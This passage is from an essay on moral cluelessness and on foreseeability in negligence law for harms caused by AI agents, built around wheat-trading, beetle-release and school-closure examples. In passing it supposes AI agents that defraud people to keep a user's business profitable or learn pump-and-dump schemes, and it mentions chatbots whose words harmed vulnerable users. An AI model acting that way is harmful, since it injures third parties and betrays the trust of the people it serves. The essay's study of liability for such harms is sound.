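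Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. After each toss, the player keeps the same coin if it landed the way it usually does and otherwise switches to the other. If the player starts with the heads coin, the hundredth toss lands heads about 50.8% of the time. The choice of the first coin still affects how a particular game goes, but by the hundredth toss it has almost no effect on the odds.

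Another easy reply to Lenman is that the unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves objects that they cancel only partly. Suppose an act has n independent effects of size 1, each equally likely to be good or bad. The average size of the net effect, ignoring its sign, is approximately

√(2n/π)

With 10,000 effects, most cancel out, but the remainder is still about 80 times as large as any one of them. If the act also has a foreseeable benefit of size 1, there is a 49.6% chance that the unforeseen effects outweigh it. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

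### Effects that are equally likely either way

Greaves's own reply is to compare acts by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Take two outcomes, E₁ and E₂, with values V₁ and V₂. Let p be the probability that selling the wheat would lead to E₁ and holding it to E₂, and let q be the probability of the reverse. Together, these possibilities change the difference in expected value between selling and holding by

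(p − q) × (V₁ − V₂)

If E₁ is a famine, V₁ − V₂ may be enormous. But if selling is exactly as likely to bring the famine as to prevent it, p − q is zero and so is the product. The agent can then choose by the effects it can foresee, such as the risk to pensions. (An impact penalty could still count the unforeseen effects, since it charges the agent for changing the world whether the change is good or bad.)

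Greaves treats any effect as foreseeable if an act makes it more or less likely in a definite way, even when the effect remains very unlikely. If the agent has reason to think that selling raises the importer's chance of bankruptcy from 1.0% to 1.2%, it has to include the extra 0.2 percentage points in its calculation, although it cannot predict the bankruptcy.

Lenman thinks that a foreseeable benefit gives a consequentialist only a very weak reason to act when so much else is at stake. The MIT notes seem right to reply that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Lenman also objects that the only reason to follow expected value is that it produces better actual results, and a clueless person cannot know that it does. This is close to true for a single act, since the foreseeable benefit in the example above raises the chance that the act turns out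 better only from 50% to 50.4%. But the advantage becomes large over many acts.

### The principle of indifference

Setting p equal to q relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman rejects this principle, and many philosophers of probability do too, because it can lead to contradictions. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours.

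Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Statisticians analysing a medical trial often start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before the data arrive. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's interpretation of a test result. In the case of the old lady, any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her does, so it would be arbitrary to believe one more than the other. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle exactly. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, goes further, saying that the principle has no independent defence but that people cannot reason about what to do without it, just as they cannot do without learning from experience.

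For a chaotic system, knowledge of how the system behaves justifies equal probabilities better than a lack of evidence does. Past the predictability horizon, an act that does not change the system's long-run averages does not change the best forecast either. A meteorologist who gives the same chance of rain next spring whether or not a cloud-seeding plane makes one flight is relying on such knowledge. The argument is less secure for markets, which may not be chaotic, and it does not apply to acts that change the averages.

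### Real reasons that conflict

Greaves calls the cases described so far "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, an agent has some reasons to expect one act's unforeseen effects to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Its supporters often recommend the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counts the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. Saving children also affects population size, because they may have children of their own and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. Foreign funding might also weaken governments' incentive to provide health care. There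 are serious arguments that these effects are good and serious arguments that they are bad. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not justify treating them as equally strong.

Closing schools in an epidemic has the same structure. Suppose that closing a district's schools gains 100 years of healthy life in the short term. The closure may also harm the pupils' later health by interrupting their education, or it may lead the district to improve its ventilation and prevent illness for decades. Say that the lasting effect will be either a gain or a loss of 1,000 years, and let p be the probability of a gain. The expected total is

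100 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 900

The expected total is positive if p is above 0.45. If the evidence supports any value of p from 0.3 to 0.7, the total could be anywhere from −300 to 500 years. Choosing 0.5 would give 100, but the ministry would have no good reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4, which gives −100.

Greaves considers three rules for deciding with such a range of probabilities. The first allows an act unless some alternative is better at every value in the range, so the ministry may close the schools or keep them open. The second forbids an act if some alternative is better at even one value, so the ministry may do neither. Under the third, there is no definite fact about which act is permissible. Greaves thinks the third is the most promising explanation of why these decisions feel so uncomfortable, because the other two leave the ministry with an arbitrary choice, and arbitrary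 choices don't usually distress people. She also doubts that the discomfort proves much, since choosing a job or a degree course has the same structure and most people manage it.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, links the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness to how easily small changes in circumstances would break a causal chain. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different lives, so that link is robust. The link between helping the old lady and the birth of a particular child is extremely fragile because it depends on countless other details. Friederich argues that cluelessness is usually simple when the unforeseen effects would come through fragile chains and complex when they might come through robust ones.

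The wheat sale and the beetle release differ in how fragile their causal chains are. The chain from the sale to the importer is very fragile. The beetles reached the orchards only because of unusual winds, but once settled there, they might have crowded out the hoverfly under many conditions. The principle of indifference does not help the agricultural agency, because there is no equally plausible story in which leaving the beetles in their cages crowds out the hoverfly.

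Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails because apparently simple cases turn out to be complex. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. Children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, and may then give to the causes that Greaves finds hard to assess. Yim thinks that if social scientists looked, they would find some connection of this kind for most acts that affect other people.

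This shows that exact symmetry is rare, as Friederich also accepts. A person who helps the old lady, for example, is more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son. Friederich therefore counts cluelessness as simple when there is no reason to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be *substantially* better than those of another. The grandchildren's stories hardly give such a reason, because each link in them is weak. Friederich's version preserves the distinction for a person who helps one old lady, but a very small difference in expected effects may still matter if an agent performs the same act millions of times.

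### Effects nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives a more sweeping argument. Greaves's examples involve possible effects that somebody can name, such as population growth. DiGiovanni is concerned with "unawareness", which covers effects that nobody has thought of or that people can describe only vaguely. The argument has three premises:

- To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone it affects, a person needs grounds for thinking that a better-informed version of themselves, able to consider every consequence, would expect it to do more good.
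- If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, there are no such grounds.
- When the consequences include everything that will ever happen, everyone's understanding is too coarse.

It follows that concern for all consequences never gives anyone a reason to prefer one act to another. DiGiovanni does not accept that the unknown effects can be assumed to cancel out. Discovering a new possible effect should change a person's view of the effects still undiscovered, but it is unclear in which direction.

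According to DiGiovanni, honesty, compassion and other moral rules can still guide people because they do not depend on adding up every consequence. The argument therefore has little force against an agent with a narrow job. The pension fund's agent was managing pensions within an exchange's rules and did not need to estimate how the sale would affect the whole future. The argument would matter much more for an agent instructed to do as much good as possible.

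The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, held a competition for replies in the summer of 2026. It received 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, gave prizes to three essays but withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds.

Elliott Thornley argues in his winning essay that some options can be ruled out even when the probabilities are vague. Suppose a health ministry has one testing team, and there is an outbreak in either the north or the south. The team will save 10 lives if it goes to the region with the outbreak and none if it goes to the other. At headquarters it will save 4 lives either way. If the chance that the outbreak is in the north could be anything from 30% to 70%, neither region is better than headquarters at every value in that range. But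 tossing a coin to choose between the regions saves 5 lives on average at every value, so the ministry can rule out headquarters.

Magnus Vinding proposes measuring how strongly the evidence supports an act. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges of expected value and divides it by half the ranges' combined width. If keeping the schools open counts as zero and closing them has a range from −300 to 500, the result is 100/400, or 0.25. A range from −10 to 500 would give 0.96. The strict comparison leaves both cases undecided, although the second case for closing is far stronger. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, thought that in practice the ends of such ranges are too vague for the calculation to help.

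The third winning essay defends a version of "bracketing", an idea from *Bracketing Cluelessness* by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues. A person who brackets sets aside the consequences they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. In the essay's version, the agent considers each affected person separately and ignores those for whom it cannot tell which act is better. The pension fund's agent could tell that selling would be better for the pensioners but had no idea which act would be better for any particular importer, so on this version it should sell, which fits common sense. DiGiovanni doubts that this approach works for acts such as donating bednets, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

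### Simulated agents that learn by acting

Another reply, *The Learning Trap*, is an essay by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which dan.pandori (2026) posted along with the simulations it describes. In the first simulation, agents repeatedly chose between a safe option worth zero and ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. Trying a project gave the agent noisy information about its value.

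One agent used a single set of probabilities, and two others used a range. The cautious one took the safe option unless a project looked good at every point in its range, while the free one picked at random among the options that no other option clearly beat. After 500 steps, the agent with single probabilities had earned about 661 on average and the free one about 670, a difference small enough to be chance. The cautious agent earned zero because it never acted in 300 runs. Its range stayed too wide for any project to pass its test, and only acting could have narrowed it.

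The second simulation removed the feedback. The agents chose once between two acts with equal and opposite values and never saw the result. A best guess did no better than a coin toss, and the essay accepts that this supports DiGiovanni's position.

In the third simulation, an agent earned 1 per step in a familiar activity and could enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the unfamiliar activity was good and paid 2 per step. Otherwise the agent lost 50 at once and went back to the familiar activity, having missed one step's earnings there. Over T steps, exploring gains T if it goes well and loses 51 if it goes badly, so it is worth trying if

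p > 51/(T + 51)

With 10 steps, p has to be above 0.84 for exploring to be better, but with 500 steps 0.09 is enough. An agent that has 500 steps and knows only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.9 can therefore conclude that exploring is better. The essay argues that a person can be clueless about single acts and still have good reason to prefer a policy of acting and learning.

DiGiovanni makes three points in reply. First, the unawareness argument is not a case for doing nothing, since inaction has unknown consequences too. Second, learning some new considerations is much easier than learning all the ones that could reverse a judgment. Third, nobody knows T, the number of steps the agent has. By the formula, when p is as low as 0.15 the agent needs at least 289 steps to justify exploring, so an agent that may have 200 or 500 cannot tell whether to explore.

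The simulations are most useful for separating what an agent can learn from what it cannot. The wheat agent sees within minutes how an order moves the price, so the first simulation is a fair model of learning to trade without disturbing the market. But the agent never finds out which importer its sale ruined or saved, and the second simulation is a closer model of that. The third is a poor model of the beetle release because its harm is a single loss of known size, while the harm from beetles can grow as they breed.

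### Single acts and repeated policies

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, answers Lenman with a statistical argument. Even if nobody can predict the consequences of one act, some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, and people have good reason to follow strategies based on those patterns. Such a strategy need not be conscious or aim at good consequences, so the way a trained AI agent usually places its orders would count as one.

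An example with Greaves's random effects shows why repetition matters. Suppose each act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and 10,000 unforeseen effects of size 1, each equally likely to be good or bad.

| Number of acts | Total foreseeable benefit | Typical size of the net unforeseen effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 250,000 |

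The expected benefit grows in proportion to the number of acts, but the random part of the outcome grows only with the square root of that number. So although a single act is only slightly more likely to do good than harm, ten million acts together are almost certain to do good. This answers Lenman's objection that following expected value cannot be expected to produce better results, at least for someone who acts often enough.

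The same reasoning applies to small increases in risk. Suppose an act raises the risk of serious harm from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. A person who does it once will almost certainly hurt nobody, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a degree of blame of at most one in a million. If copies of an AI agent do it ten million times, the expected number of harms rises from 10 to 20. The agent's policy has then probably hurt about ten people, but nobody can tell which of the victims would otherwise have escaped harm. The attributable fraction is exactly 50% for each victim, so every claim would narrowly fail under the more-likely-than-not standard.

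The developer is in a much better position than any victim to discover that the agent has raised the rate of harm. If the agent had made no difference, 20 or more harms would occur only about 0.3% of the time, assuming that they were independent and the usual rate was well known. Ten actions by a single copy would almost never be followed by even one harm, and the same is true of a careful human professional. Since each professional works a little differently, no one person chooses what all of them do, whereas the developer of a widely copied agent chooses what every copy does and can change them all at once. The developer can therefore be answerable for the agent's policy even if nobody is answerable for a particular act.

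Yim's objection is stronger for AI agents, because a systematic effect too weak to matter when one person helps one old lady may matter a great deal when ten million copies of an agent do the same. A developer therefore has more reason than an individual to look for such effects.

Repetition helps only if the acts are reasonably independent. Burch-Brown says that simple long-run behaviour may emerge when the small influences on the outcomes are numerous and independent, or when their connections cancel out. Copies of one model often fail this condition because they respond to the same news in the same way. Suppose that each of ten million acts has a net effect of size 1, which is bad 50.1% of the time and good 49.9%. The expected total is a net harm of 20,000. If the effects are independent, the standard deviation is about 3,200, so the harm is easy to distinguish from chance. If each pair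 of effects has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is about a million, and the harm is too small to distinguish from chance. Ten million sales on the same morning are more like one enormous sale, and the developer could have foreseen its effect on the price.

Even many independent repetitions of an action reveal little about its effects far beyond the predictability horizon. In Shiller's coin game, starting with the heads coin instead of the tails coin raises the chance of heads on the hundredth toss by 1.7 percentage points, or about 17,000 extra heads in a million games. By the five-hundredth toss, the difference is about one in a billion, too small to detect in a million games. A policy can still have effects that far ahead if it keeps changing the conditions for later events. A trading agent that regularly drives other buyers out of the wheat market makes bankruptcies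 more common every year, even though no single sale has a lasting effect on the odds of bankruptcy.

A policy's developer can also face complex cluelessness. Burch-Brown notes that larger actions may have correspondingly larger hidden consequences. Comparing thousands of school closures could show whether they reduce outbreaks that winter, but the ministry would have to wait decades to find out how the lost schooling affected the pupils.

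## Foreseeability in the law of negligence

A developer can be responsible for how its agents generally behave even if nobody could have known which action would hurt whom. Victims who want compensation would usually start with the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Foreseeability matters at three points in a negligence claim, and the same harm can count as foreseeable at one and unforeseeable at another.

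### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In American state courts, a person who sues for negligence has to establish what Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, lists as duty, breach, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. Factual causation usually means the but-for test. Foreseeability matters for three of the others:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. A judge decides this, and in most states the judge considers whether harm was foreseeable.
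- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. A jury usually decides this, weighing how likely and how serious the foreseeable harms were against the precautions available.
- Proximate cause: the harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness. A jury usually decides this too, by asking whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk.

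Breach depends on the risk a person took, not on the harm that resulted. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They were equally careless, but they owe very different damages.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests judging reliance on an AI agent by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. If B is the cost of a precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would remove, then leaving the precaution out is careless when

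B < P × L

Suppose that before releasing the beetles, the agricultural agency could have surveyed native insects in the surrounding districts for $20,000, and that acting on the results would have cut the chance of a $2 million crop loss from 3% to 1%. P is 2% and P × L is $40,000, which is more than the survey would have cost, so skipping it is careless. The 2% is a total over every district the beetles might reach and every wind that might carry them. The agency needs to know only this total, even though each route may be too unlikely for anyone to think of.

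In the original wheat, beetle and school cases, nobody skipped a precaution that a careful expert would have taken. All three claims would therefore fail at breach, and no court would need to consider proximate cause. To see how proximate cause works, suppose from here on that the agency did skip a worthwhile survey.

### How far liability follows a careless act

In *Re Polemis* (1921), dock workers unloading a ship let a plank fall into the hold. The plank struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. A falling plank might have been expected to dent something, but nobody could reasonably have expected a spark. The English Court of Appeal held the ship's charterers, who employed the workers, liable for the whole loss because it followed directly from the careless act. Even this generous rule would not have helped the grain importer, whose bankruptcy followed from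 the wheat sale only through thousands of other people's decisions.

New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* in 1928. A railway guard helping a passenger onto a moving train dislodged the man's parcel. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because the guard's action posed no foreseeable danger to someone standing where she was. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else and that liability is limited by proximate cause, which is a question of fairness and policy for the jury. American courts still disagree about whether duty or proximate cause should limit liability. Under Cardozo's approach, growers in a distant district would have to show that the release foreseeably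 endangered people like them.

*Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co. Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound*, rejected the *Polemis* rule. The Privy Council, then a court of appeal for Australia, decided the case. A ship had spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. Hot metal fell on floating waste, which set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council held that this did not make them liable for a fire, because the damage had to be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

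The owners of two ships that burned in the same fire sued separately and won in 1966. This time there was evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire, and the Privy Council held that a reasonable person does not ignore a small risk that can be avoided without expense. Foreseeability therefore depends on the evidence of what people in the defendant's position should have known. A deployer whose defence is that a harm was unforeseeable may lose to a later claimant who has better expert evidence.

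In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free archive of court decisions, the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. *Remoteness of Damages* recounts the defence lawyer's argument that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything to expect of a small lamp. The House of Lords rejected this argument. It held that burns were the foreseeable danger of leaving lamps near children, and that it did not matter that these burns came about in an unforeseeable way.

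Later that year the Court of Appeal heard a similar case, *Doughty v Turner*, and decided it the other way. A factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten salt. The heat made the cover give off steam, which nobody knew would happen, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. In its judgment, also on BAILII, the court noted that the employer would not have been liable if the staff had lowered the cover in on purpose, because everyone thought this was safe. A splash was foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. Both victims were burned by something known to be hot, but the House of Lords compared the burns with those that were foreseeable, while the Court of Appeal compared the eruption with a splash.

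### Frail victims and the harm within the risk

A person who carelessly injures someone is liable for the resulting harm even if the victim's unusual frailty made it worse than a reasonable person would have foreseen. Lawyers call this the thin-skull or eggshell-skull rule. In *Smith v Leech Brain*, an English case of 1962, a drop of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn set off a cancer in tissue that was already prone to become malignant, and he died. His employer was liable for the death, although a reasonable person would have foreseen only the burn.

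The thin-skull rule does not make a defendant liable for whatever damage a small push does through a chaotic system, although a claimant might compare such a system to a thin skull. The rule applies only when the defendant carelessly caused this victim a foreseeable kind of injury, and it makes the defendant pay for the injury's unforeseeable severity. If a careless deployment foreseeably infects the residents of a care home, the deployer cannot object that they were old and ill. The rule does not extend to strangers whom the harm reaches months later through a long chain of events.

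The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, instead limits a careless person's liability to physical harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its well-known illustration, a hunter gives a child a loaded gun, and she drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it, even though anyone could have foreseen that a child might drop something heavy.

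### How generally to describe the harm

Courts that ask whether a kind of harm was foreseeable have to decide in how much detail to describe the harm. The table describes the growers' loss at three levels of detail, each with an illustrative probability that someone might have given it before the release.

| Description of the harm | Probability | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| An introduced insect does some damage that nobody intended | 15% | Yes. Regulators approve species before release for this reason. |
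| The beetles spread and crowd out a native pollinator, and a crop fails | 3% | Probably, if a competent entomologist would have known that the beetle competes with other insects. |
| After odd winds and a late frost, the beetles reach this district in the eighth month and crowd out this hoverfly | 0.0003% | No. |

The same event can be described in more or less detail. Adding a detail can only make a description less probable, so a lawyer can make almost any harm unforeseeable by adding enough of them. Leaving details out makes it more probable, and under a description as general as "somebody somewhere will be worse off", every harm is foreseeable.

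Under the Restatement, the choice of description depends on which risk made the conduct careless. Skipping the survey was careless because the beetles might displace insects that matter to farmers. That points to the middle description, under which the growers would probably pass the test. Suppose instead that the agency surveyed the insects but failed to check the beetles for a fungus that spoils grain. The growers' loss would be just as foreseeable, but they would fail the test because their loss had nothing to do with the fungus.

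Only the third description requires a weather forecast, because the chance that released beetles will spread somewhere depends on long-run averages alone. A court that followed *Hughes* would treat the harm as foreseeable even though the winds and frost that led to it were not. A deployer who argues that chaos made the harm unforeseeable is in effect asking the court to use the third description.

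For the wheat sale, no middle description works as well. Any large sale has a small chance of fitting the description "a large sale disturbs the market and a buyer on another continent goes bankrupt," which gives the trader no reason to choose one day over another. A description is useful to a court if it identifies a risk that a precaution could have reduced. The agency had its survey, but the pension fund had already spread its order over several hours.

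### Abungu's argument that developers choose opacity

Abungu focuses mainly on agents that surprise their developers. The article covers personal injury claims in the United States against developers of agents that manage long tasks by themselves or go further and write and run their own code. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the mistake came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated.

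The strength of that defence depends on the state. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage. Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability. Iowa's and Nebraska's courts presume a duty but let strong policy reasons override it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge there might accept the developer's argument and dismiss the claim before it reaches a jury. Kentucky gave up a similar approach partly because its judges were dismissing too many claims.

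Abungu thinks judges should not accept the argument, because developers' own choices cause the unpredictability. Engineers specify a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave everything else out. A coffee machine's designer specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Developers of AI agents make similar "abstraction choices", a term that builds on work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. They let training find whatever internal rules give the most accurate results, though simpler models such as decision trees would be easier to understand. With reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and leave the method of earning it to training. Developers benefit from the extra performance, so Abungu considers it unfair to let them use the resulting opacity as a defence.

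Abungu cites *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, to show that judges sometimes shift the burden of proof when defendants' own conduct has made it hard for the victim to prove the claim. Two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction, and the injured man could not prove whose shot had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his.

The proposed reform has three parts:

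- States that already make it easy to establish a duty should change nothing.
- Where policy reasons can defeat a duty, judges should accept only extraordinary ones, such as national security. States that examine each case in detail should instead treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable at the duty stage.
- Juries should go on examining the facts in detail when they consider breach and proximate cause.

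In the hospital example, the patient's family would no longer have to show at the outset that anyone could have predicted this particular scheduling error. They would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was closely enough related to the risks this carelessness created. Abungu limits the reform to personal injury because courts have long protected people's bodies more strongly than their finances, and because an injury can leave victims and their dependants with lasting losses.

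Abungu answers three objections to the claim that opacity is a choice. The first is that unpredictability comes from the technology itself, such as when abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Abungu replies that building such a model is itself an abstraction choice, and that more thoughtful choices could reduce the opacity. The second is that companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu regards this as a late attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. This is true, but courts have often held that a common practice was careless.

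The reply about the technology is the least convincing. A hospital could schedule operations with a transparent program, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so the choice is largely whether to build such agents at all. The argument for letting juries hear these cases does not depend on this point, since a developer knows far more than a patient's family about how an agent works and which tests it has passed.

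Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have criticized the removal of foreseeability from the duty stage, arguing that nobody can take precautions against a harm they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability still limits liability at the later stages, that access to a court matters in itself, and that the prospect of lawsuits may lead developers to take general precautions, such as using more transparent models.

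### What Weil and Herbosch would change

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would relax the foreseeability requirement at the proximate cause stage, which Abungu wants to leave unchanged. According to Abungu, Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. Weil is in effect asking courts to prefer the broader descriptions in the table. This would help claimants whose cases reach a jury, but not those whose cases a judge has already dismissed for lack of a duty.

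Herbosch thinks existing law needs little change, because it already requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. Everyone knows that AI agents make mistakes, and the mistakes lead to recognizable harms such as wrong diagnoses and car crashes. Herbosch assumes that current systems do specific tasks, and accepts that more autonomous ones might make even the category of harm unpredictable. The assumption that systems do specific tasks already looks dated. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the models behind today's agents as among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. When one agent can trade wheat, write software and book surgery, the list of foreseeable categories becomes very long and less useful for deciding which precautions to take.

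The three authors agree that a developer should not escape liability merely because the exact sequence of events was unexpected. They disagree mainly about at which stage of a case this does the most harm to victims' claims. Abungu's answer seems right for states like New York, but Weil's proposal would matter more where courts already presume a duty.

### Unpredictability that nobody engineered

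Abungu's argument does not apply to the beetle release as first described. Even if anyone could have read the agent's reasons for choosing each valley, the reasons would have been good ones, and the beetles would still have reached the orchards. The uncertainty came from the winds rather than the developer's design, and using a simpler model would not have helped the developer predict them. Esper and Keating's objection is much stronger here, since more transparent models would not have prevented the loss.

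The proposed duty might not cover such cases anyway. The growers' lost crop and the importer's lost business are not personal injuries. The deaths in the care home are personal injuries, but the agent that closed the schools did not malfunction, nobody misused it, and it was not misaligned, since it did what the ministry wanted. Abungu describes the duty more broadly in one place, as covering all personal injuries that a developer's autonomous agents cause. Under that version, the residents' families would establish a duty but fail to prove breach, because closing the schools was reasonable.

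The developer may still have caused part of the unpredictability, since similar or very fast agents may make a system harder to forecast. A developer chooses how alike the copies are, and developers and deployers together choose how fast the agents act and how many run. If identical agents at fifty agricultural agencies released beetles in the same week, and this made the insects' spread harder to predict, the developer could not attribute that added uncertainty to the weather. Abungu's argument would then apply to the part of the uncertainty that the developer's choices had added.

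### Whether choosing to deploy can be careless

Perhaps the deployer's choice to act in an unpredictable system could take the place of the developer's choice to build an opaque model. Herbosch offers some support for this, arguing that when nobody can effectively supervise an agent, the main issue becomes whether it was reasonable to use the agent at all, and to keep using it once its performance was known. Choosing an agent that is clearly unsuited to the task is usually careless.

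Weil is less hopeful for claimants. To prove carelessness, they must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current American law, not building or deploying the system does not count as one. The two positions are compatible if there was a safer way to do the same job. A hospital that uses an unreliable agent when it has a reliable one is careless in its choice, but a claimant who objects only to the hospital's use of AI has a much harder case.

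In the beetle case, releasing the beetles added risk, but letting an agent pick the valleys was not careless, because it added none. Suppose controlling the aphids was worth $500,000 to farmers, no survey or other precaution was worth its cost, and the release carried a 3% chance of a $2 million crop loss. The expected loss is $60,000, so a reasonable agency would go ahead. If the crop then fails, the growers bear the $2 million loss, although other farmers enjoyed the benefit.

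Herbosch explains that under negligence law, the victim bears whatever harm remains once the person creating the risk has taken reasonable care. Herbosch adds that negligence may also fail to discourage people from doing a risky thing too often. An agency that makes a hundred careful releases can expect three of them to cause crop losses, and may never have to pay for any. Choosing to act in a chaotic system can make someone liable for negligence if the foreseeable risks outweighed the benefits, or if a safer way of getting those benefits was available. Knowing that something unpredictable will follow is not enough, because unpredictable consequences also follow from doing nothing. Making the agency pay for every careful release that went wrong would require strict liability.

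*Acting with AI* (2026) lists control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task as the most important variables in lawsuits over AI agents. In all three original cases, the deployer authorized the act and the agent did not deviate from its task, so the deployer is a more natural defendant than the developer. But these facts do not show that the deployer was careless.

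### Pure economic loss

Most negligence claims by people who lose money because of an agent's trading would fail for another reason. Ordinary negligence law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two American cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat could not recover for losing the use of it during repairs because they did not own it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a report that accountants had carelessly prepared on a client's finances. The lender's negligence claim failed because it had no special relationship with the accountants.

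The grain importer would lose for the same reason, even if the pension fund had been careless and the bankruptcy had been foreseeable. Most people who sold shares at the bottom of the 2010 flash crash would lose for that reason too, unless they could rely on a contract or financial regulation.

A main reason for the rule is that financial losses spread without any clear limit, and a chaotic market is an extreme example. In the earlier calculation, a sale ruined 1,188 importers but raised the total number of bankruptcies by only 200. If importers could sue, the fund would have to pay all 1,188. The rule prevents this, but it also leaves no remedy for the 200 extra bankruptcies.

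The fruit growers are a borderline case. They owned the orchards, but the beetles did not damage the trees, and the hoverflies belonged to nobody. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, an English case from 1965, cattle auctioneers claimed that a virus had escaped from a laboratory and forced their markets to close. They lost because they owned none of the cattle at risk, although the judge accepted that the institute owed a duty to the cattle's owners. The growers are like the cattle owners if a court regards fruit that never formed as damage to the orchard, but closer to the auctioneers if it regards the fruit as lost income.

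Ramakrishnan would make a narrow exception for AI agents. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it. The main example is an agent that defrauds someone to keep its user's business profitable. Ramakrishnan finds some support in a 2023 decision of New York's highest court, which let a fraud victim sue the bank that had carelessly supervised the employee responsible. The exception might help victims of trading agents that learn to run pump-and-dump schemes, but not the importer, because selling wheat within the exchange's limits is not a wrong when a person does it.

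Courts have barely begun to address these problems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about refunds. The loss was purely financial, but the passenger was a customer who had relied on the airline's answer. That gave him a special relationship with the airline, which the importer and the pension fund lack with the defendants in their cases. Ramakrishnan reports that American courts have begun hearing their first major group of lawsuits over general-purpose models, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida. These mostly concern what chatbots said to vulnerable users, some of whom killed themselves, so the victims dealt directly with the system. In 2026 Abungu still treats injuries by autonomous agents as an issue courts will soon have to decide. A claim would be harder to win than any of these if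 the claimant never dealt with the agent and the harm reached them months later through other people's decisions.

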